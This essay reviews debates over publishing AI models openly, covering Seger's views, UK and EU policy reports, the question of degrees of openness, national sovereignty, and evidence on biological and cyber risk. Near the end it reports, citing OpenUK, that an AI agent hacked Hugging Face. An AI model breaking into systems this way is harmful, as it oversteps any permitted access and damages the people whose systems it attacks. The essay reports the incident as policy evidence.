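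Seger had argued on the Carnegie Council podcast that access is of little use to researchers who have no funding. She compared the roughly $100 million that the British government was putting into its AI Safety Institute with the $10 billion that a company might soon spend on training one model. She said that anybody who wanted open models for the sake of safety research should first want more money for that research.

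For the British government, *Open Horizons* offered a menu of policies. OpenUK's *State of Open The UK in 2024 Phase Four* (2024), from a body that promotes open technology in Britain, lists ten. Five are investments:

- support for open-source communities
- public infrastructure, including national foundation models, computing power and open data libraries
- work on threat models and ways to reduce risk
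- research on the economic effects of opening models and of restricting them
- rewards for breakthroughs in safety or social benefit

The other five concern regulation. The government could require the makers of closed models to disclose important information about safety and function, and could exempt models that meet specified standards of openness from some rules. It could also clarify who is liable for harm, define how the AI Safety Institute should help start-ups and open-source developers with safety, and release more government data.

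None of the ten options would ban publishing or require a licence for it. The GovAI report's options for government had included licensing and fines, while most of these would help open developers or make closed ones disclose more. The two lists are compatible, since Seger and colleagues had wanted strong measures only where the stakes were very high, and listing an option does not commit anyone to supporting it. But by 2024 the work focused on ordinary cases, where everyone already agreed that openness was good.

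### Is openness a matter of degree?

The Open Source Initiative rejects the premise, found in much of this work, that openness comes in degrees. Its post *There are no "Degrees of Open"* argues that open source is about the freedom to use, study, modify and share, which people either have or lack. If a developer restricts how people may use a model, or gives no details of its training data, the model is not open source, even if everything else is public. Projects can differ in their aims and how they are run without being more or less free.

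The Initiative fears that vague language lets companies keep control while enjoying a reputation for openness. It points to the rise of cloud computing, when large platforms turned open-source projects into proprietary services and gave little back. But open-source licences often permitted this, so a stricter use of the word "open" would not have prevented it.

In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a contributor to the Initiative's forum complains that a paper grading models by their components helps "open washers", companies that claim more openness than they offer. The contributor suggests adding a final column to show whether each model meets the definition.

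This suggestion shows that the two views can largely coexist. Whether a model is open source is a yes-or-no question, but models that are not open source still differ in how much access they provide. A researcher can do far more with Llama 2 than with a model whose weights are secret, although neither is open source. The Open Source Initiative calls open weights "a milestone in opening up AI systems" that stops short of the transparency many researchers want, which suggests that openness comes in degrees. Seger reserved "open source" for the strict sense and corrected her hosts on Hear This Idea when they applied it to Meta's models.

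The objection is stronger when a law rewards openness. The EU's AI Act eases some requirements for AI released under "free and open-source licences", and OpenUK reports significant concern that companies will claim to qualify without meeting the standard. The exemption listed as an option in *Open Horizons* would have the same problem. Placing models on a spectrum does not settle which ones qualify, so somebody has to set a cutoff. The G7 group of large economies set several in a 2026 statement on AI openness. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, the statement describes openness as something that "is not binary" and sorts models into four tiers based on five components. The Open Source Initiative was among those that advised on the text.

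A single spectrum may also be too simple. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) propose "differential openness", in which each component has its own scale. The components include the weights, code and data, as well as computing power, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), operating records, the applications built on top, and the people who do the work. Opening any one of them can serve one aim, such as innovation, and damage another, such as national security.

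The argument works well against Solaiman's scale if the scale is read as a ranking. One developer might publish its data and code but forbid commercial use, while another publishes weights that anyone may sell but keeps its data secret, and neither model is simply more open than the other. The argument works less well against what Seger said in July 2024, because she already treated components, documentation, release method and licence as separate dimensions. Nobel and colleagues cite her 2023 report among the works that had begun to see openness this way, and they thank her for comments on their article.

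They also explain that if lawmakers see only open and closed, prohibition becomes one of their two options. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed duties that, in the article's analysis, no developer could fulfil after publishing the weights of an advanced model. Rules for single components would give legislators other choices, but they would be harder to write because the components depend on one another. For example, permission to run a very large model is of little use to someone without access to the necessary computers.

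Another drawback of a broad concept is that companies can easily claim to meet it. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, built their classification from 98 concepts of openness, covering actions, properties of systems and ethical aims. With so many meanings available, almost any company can find one that it satisfies, perhaps by publishing a report on its safety tests while withholding everything else. "Openness" can become as vague as "democratising AI", the phrase that had irritated Seger, unless companies that claim to be open also have to say what they have opened and to whom.

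## 2025 and 2026: openness as a national strategy

In July 2025 Demos published *The Open Dividend*, a report, again supported by Mozilla, on what the UK could gain from a deliberate policy of openness in AI. It was mostly about economics and national power, whereas *Open Horizons* had been about how to be open with AI models. *Open by Design* (2025), Mozilla's post announcing the report, gives its central argument, which is that the UK and many other countries cannot outspend the US or China on AI but can "out-collaborate" them.

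Demos wanted to make models, datasets, computing power and safety tools more openly accessible. It expected this to encourage innovation, make AI cheaper to adopt, and make development safer and more transparent. It also hoped to bring AI closer to public values and give the country more control over technology it relies on, which policymakers call digital sovereignty.

The argument is plausible because models and datasets are easy to copy. Once somebody has paid to train or assemble one, thousands of firms can use it without using it up. But somebody has to buy the machines that provide computing power and decide who gets time on them, so this part of the strategy depends on spending, where the UK is weak.

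Mozilla cited a McKinsey survey of more than 700 businesses, which Mozilla had also supported, as evidence of demand. Half of the businesses already used open-source AI tools, and more than three-quarters planned to use more. Firms that considered AI vital to their competitiveness were over 40% more likely than others to use open-source models and tools. But this doesn't show that openness made them more competitive, since firms with good engineers may be both keener on AI and better able to use open tools.

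*Capability, control and growth*, which Meta commissioned from Public First, estimated that faster and wider adoption of open-source AI could add £40 billion to British growth in the decade to 2035. Public First also found that France and India, unlike the UK, had made open-source AI a core part of their national strategies.

Mozilla's announcement does not mention models that might be too dangerous to publish, the subject of the GovAI report. It lists the dangers of market dominance, bias, surveillance and weaker national resilience, which Mozilla attributes to the concentration of AI in a few firms. It presents openness as a way to improve safety. The emphasis differs from 2023, but a funder's short announcement may leave out a report's caveats, so we cannot infer that Demos had rejected the earlier concern. A government can also share safety tools widely and still want a particular model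 kept closed.

Mozilla's announcement names no authors and credits the report's argument to Demos, so the report can't be treated as Seger's personal statement, although she co-led Demos's digital programme, according to her profile at Tech Policy Press. Seger had discussed national independence herself on Hear This Idea a year earlier, and she was more guarded there about what openness could achieve.

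### Independence and market power

Seger expected governments that could afford it to buy closed models through an API. The supplier has tested the product and has a reputation to protect, whereas anyone who builds on an open model has to do the safety checks themselves. But she thought most countries probably could not afford this for their public services and would have to adapt an open model, which made openness extremely valuable to them.

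Seger did not think openness would do much to reduce the power of the largest companies. Only a handful of firms can afford to train the most advanced models, and most customers will keep buying from them. A country that adapts a foreign model also inherits the values that model's developers built in. If India's public services ran on an American model, she said, the United States would know the inner workings of that infrastructure.

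Seger also said that nobody knew whether the most expensive models would stay worth their price. If each jump in capability remained valuable enough, the largest firms would keep their lead whatever anyone else published, and one general model might also take over specialised uses. If returns diminished, customers might settle for cheaper, narrower models, where open developers compete well. Mozilla's case for *The Open Dividend* relies partly on the second outcome, because Mozilla argues that value is already moving to smaller, specialised models.

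A national strategy also needs companies to keep publishing models. Seger could only guess why Meta gave away models that cost so much to train. Perhaps it wanted developers to get used to its tools so that it could charge for later versions once switching was expensive. Or it might be giving away one product to sell another that people use with it, as a ketchup maker would gain from cheap burgers. An AI company could sell data or computing power this way. In either case, the company may stop publishing models when doing so is no longer profitable. Users would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but a country relying on future free models might not get them.

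Whittaker (2026), the president of the messaging service Signal, is more sceptical about openness as a route to sovereignty. In *Reframing Impact*, she argues that open-source AI has benefited from the reputation of open-source software without having the same effects. She accepts that it is useful because people can adapt a model, study its training data, or run it on their own premises to keep information confidential. Signal uses a small open model to find faces in photographs so that users can blur them without the pictures leaving the phone.

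But the largest firms also have data, labour, computing infrastructure, distribution networks and the ability to set technical standards, and publishing a model doesn't change that. Whittaker thinks countries outside the US and China are right to be anxious about this, and that "openness" appeals to them because it sounds like a solution. She suspects some leaders would rather accept this reassurance than admit that their form of sovereignty "is actually not sovereign".

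Seger and Whittaker agree about market power. They differ mainly on how much independence a country gets from a model it can run and alter but could not have built. *The Open Dividend* partly answers Whittaker, because it covers data and computing power as well as models. However, it assumes that the UK cannot match the leaders' spending, so these measures may help British firms without threatening the largest firms.

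Events in 2026 supported Seger's point about independence. The US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos models, and some people outside the country could no longer use them. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes from this that a foreign supplier can alter, reprice or withdraw a service with little notice. A foreign supplier cannot switch off an open model that runs on a country's own machines. But the US had also restricted exports of Nvidia's chips to China, so a country can have a model and still lack the hardware to run it well.

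*Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief from Cambridge's ai@cam, warns that British public institutions buy AI services from foreign providers while British research lacks enough customers at home. This spending may be making the country more dependent on them. Seger's account of procurement helps explain why, because each department may sensibly prefer a closed service that comes with guarantees, whatever the effect on the country as a whole.

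Openness is also an awkward way to gain national advantage because foreigners can use whatever a country publishes. Amanda Brock, the chief executive of OpenUK, makes this point in the 2026 report and adds that a licence with geopolitical restrictions would not be open. She argues that the UK should not put its money into new large models, and sees better prospects in adapting existing ones, in developer tools, and in agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. OpenUK represents the open-technology industry, so it has an interest in this advice, but the advice fits Demos's premise that the UK cannot win by spending.

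The Tony Blair Institute similarly argues that middle-sized countries can gain influence through openness without owning the most advanced models. Its paper includes an account from Ukraine, which is fine-tuning a national language model and has launched an AI assistant, Diia.AI, for government services.

The hosts of Hear This Idea asked Seger whether regulators should tolerate more risk from open models because the benefits are greater, and she said "quite possibly", depending on the use. She mentioned countries that were considering building and publishing their own model, which might be less secure but would give them a capability they controlled.

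Seger's own statements on model release from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The March 2026 paper she wrote with Casper and colleagues is about research problems and doesn't cover which models she would withhold, so her 2024 interviews are still the best guide to her position.

### How far open models lag behind

On Hear This Idea, Seger imagined a level of capability above which publishing a model would be dangerous. She expected closed models to cross it first and continue to advance. She expected open models to cross it later, either by reaching the same size or by achieving the same abilities at a smaller size. She did not say how long this would take.

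By 2026 the lag between closed and open-weight models was short. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Within days, the industry body OpenUK said it appeared to match the best closed models, though this was a judgement and not a measurement. By December the best open-weight models, all Chinese, were some months behind the strongest public closed models. OpenUK still describes the development of large models as highly concentrated, because few companies can afford it.

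So Seger was right about the order, at least for general ability. But a lag of a few months weakens one argument for withholding a model. Seger and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model might become safe to publish once society had built better defences. If someone else publishes a similar model within months, there may be time to fix vulnerable software, but hardly enough to pass and implement a law on DNA synthesis.

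Kimi K3 also shows that a single developer can achieve little by keeping its model closed. The developer avoids adding to the danger itself, but it cannot stop a competitor in another country from publishing an equivalent model.

### Whether dangerous capabilities have arrived

The GovAI report predicted that models capable of extreme harm would appear in the near future. Its most specific evidence was Anthropic's 2023 warning that AI help with biological weapons could become a serious problem in two to three years. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. The higher threshold covers new kinds.

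The timing fits the warning well, but Anthropic made the original forecast, set the threshold and assessed its own model. A company may also treat a threshold as reached because it cannot rule out the danger, so the decision does not prove that someone could build a weapon with the model's help.

The best experiment points the other way, though it tested older models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Critics of the 2023 report had complained that the evidence lacked controlled experiments. Bommasani and colleagues had argued that an attacker would still need a laboratory and considerable skill, and the trial supports their argument for beginners using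 those models.

The trial by Hong and colleagues does not contradict Anthropic's assessment. Opus 5.5 came out more than a year after the models in the trial, and a person with scientific training might get more out of any model than a novice would. A trial of this size could also miss a modest effect. The result is no reassurance about the latest open models either, because if they are only months behind the best closed ones, they are already more capable than the models tested.

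Kimi K3's general performance also does not show that it gives as much help with weapons as Opus 5.5 does. General benchmarks do not measure such help, and the developers may have excluded different material from their training data. Somebody would have to test Kimi K3 directly, including after fine-tuning, as the 2023 report recommended for any model that a developer plans to publish.

Cyberattacks were another of the report's concerns, and according to OpenUK, OpenAI admitted that an AI agent had hacked Hugging Face. This was far less serious than an attack on a power grid, but it shows that AI can break into real systems. The Stack, a technology news site that OpenUK cites, reported that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese language model for help because American models, with safeguards meant to stop attackers, had blocked its defenders. That supports Filan's objection to Seger that people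 may need capable models to defend themselves.

This evidence makes the 2023 warning more credible than it was at the time, especially for closed models. In 2024, Seger allowed that the first model unfit for public download might be very far off, but the evidence now makes that less likely.

### Rules for release when models come from abroad

*Beyond the Binary* is a current attempt at the rule Seger found missing in 2024. Its tiers of release would let developers open an advanced model only when they had credible evidence that they could effectively reduce its risks. Ideology, precedent and commercial pressure would not count as reasons.

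This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. Bommasani and colleagues had wanted policy to rest on evidence of added harm, so they would probably find it too strict. Developers could also find it hard to satisfy while the problem of making safeguards tamper-proof remains unsolved. Besides technical safeguards, *Beyond the Binary* calls for better public understanding and for institutions that can respond when something goes wrong.

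A government can enforce such a rule only on developers within its reach, and the strongest open models come from China. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* therefore combines release standards with preparation for models that Europe does not control. Europe would build defences against misuse and direct public procurement towards European developers of open-weight models. The EU's public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on everything they buy, of which AI could take only a small part. The centre argues for doing both because defences alone would leave Europe permanently dependent on others, and if Europe built open models without defences, a single incident of misuse could turn people against openness altogether.
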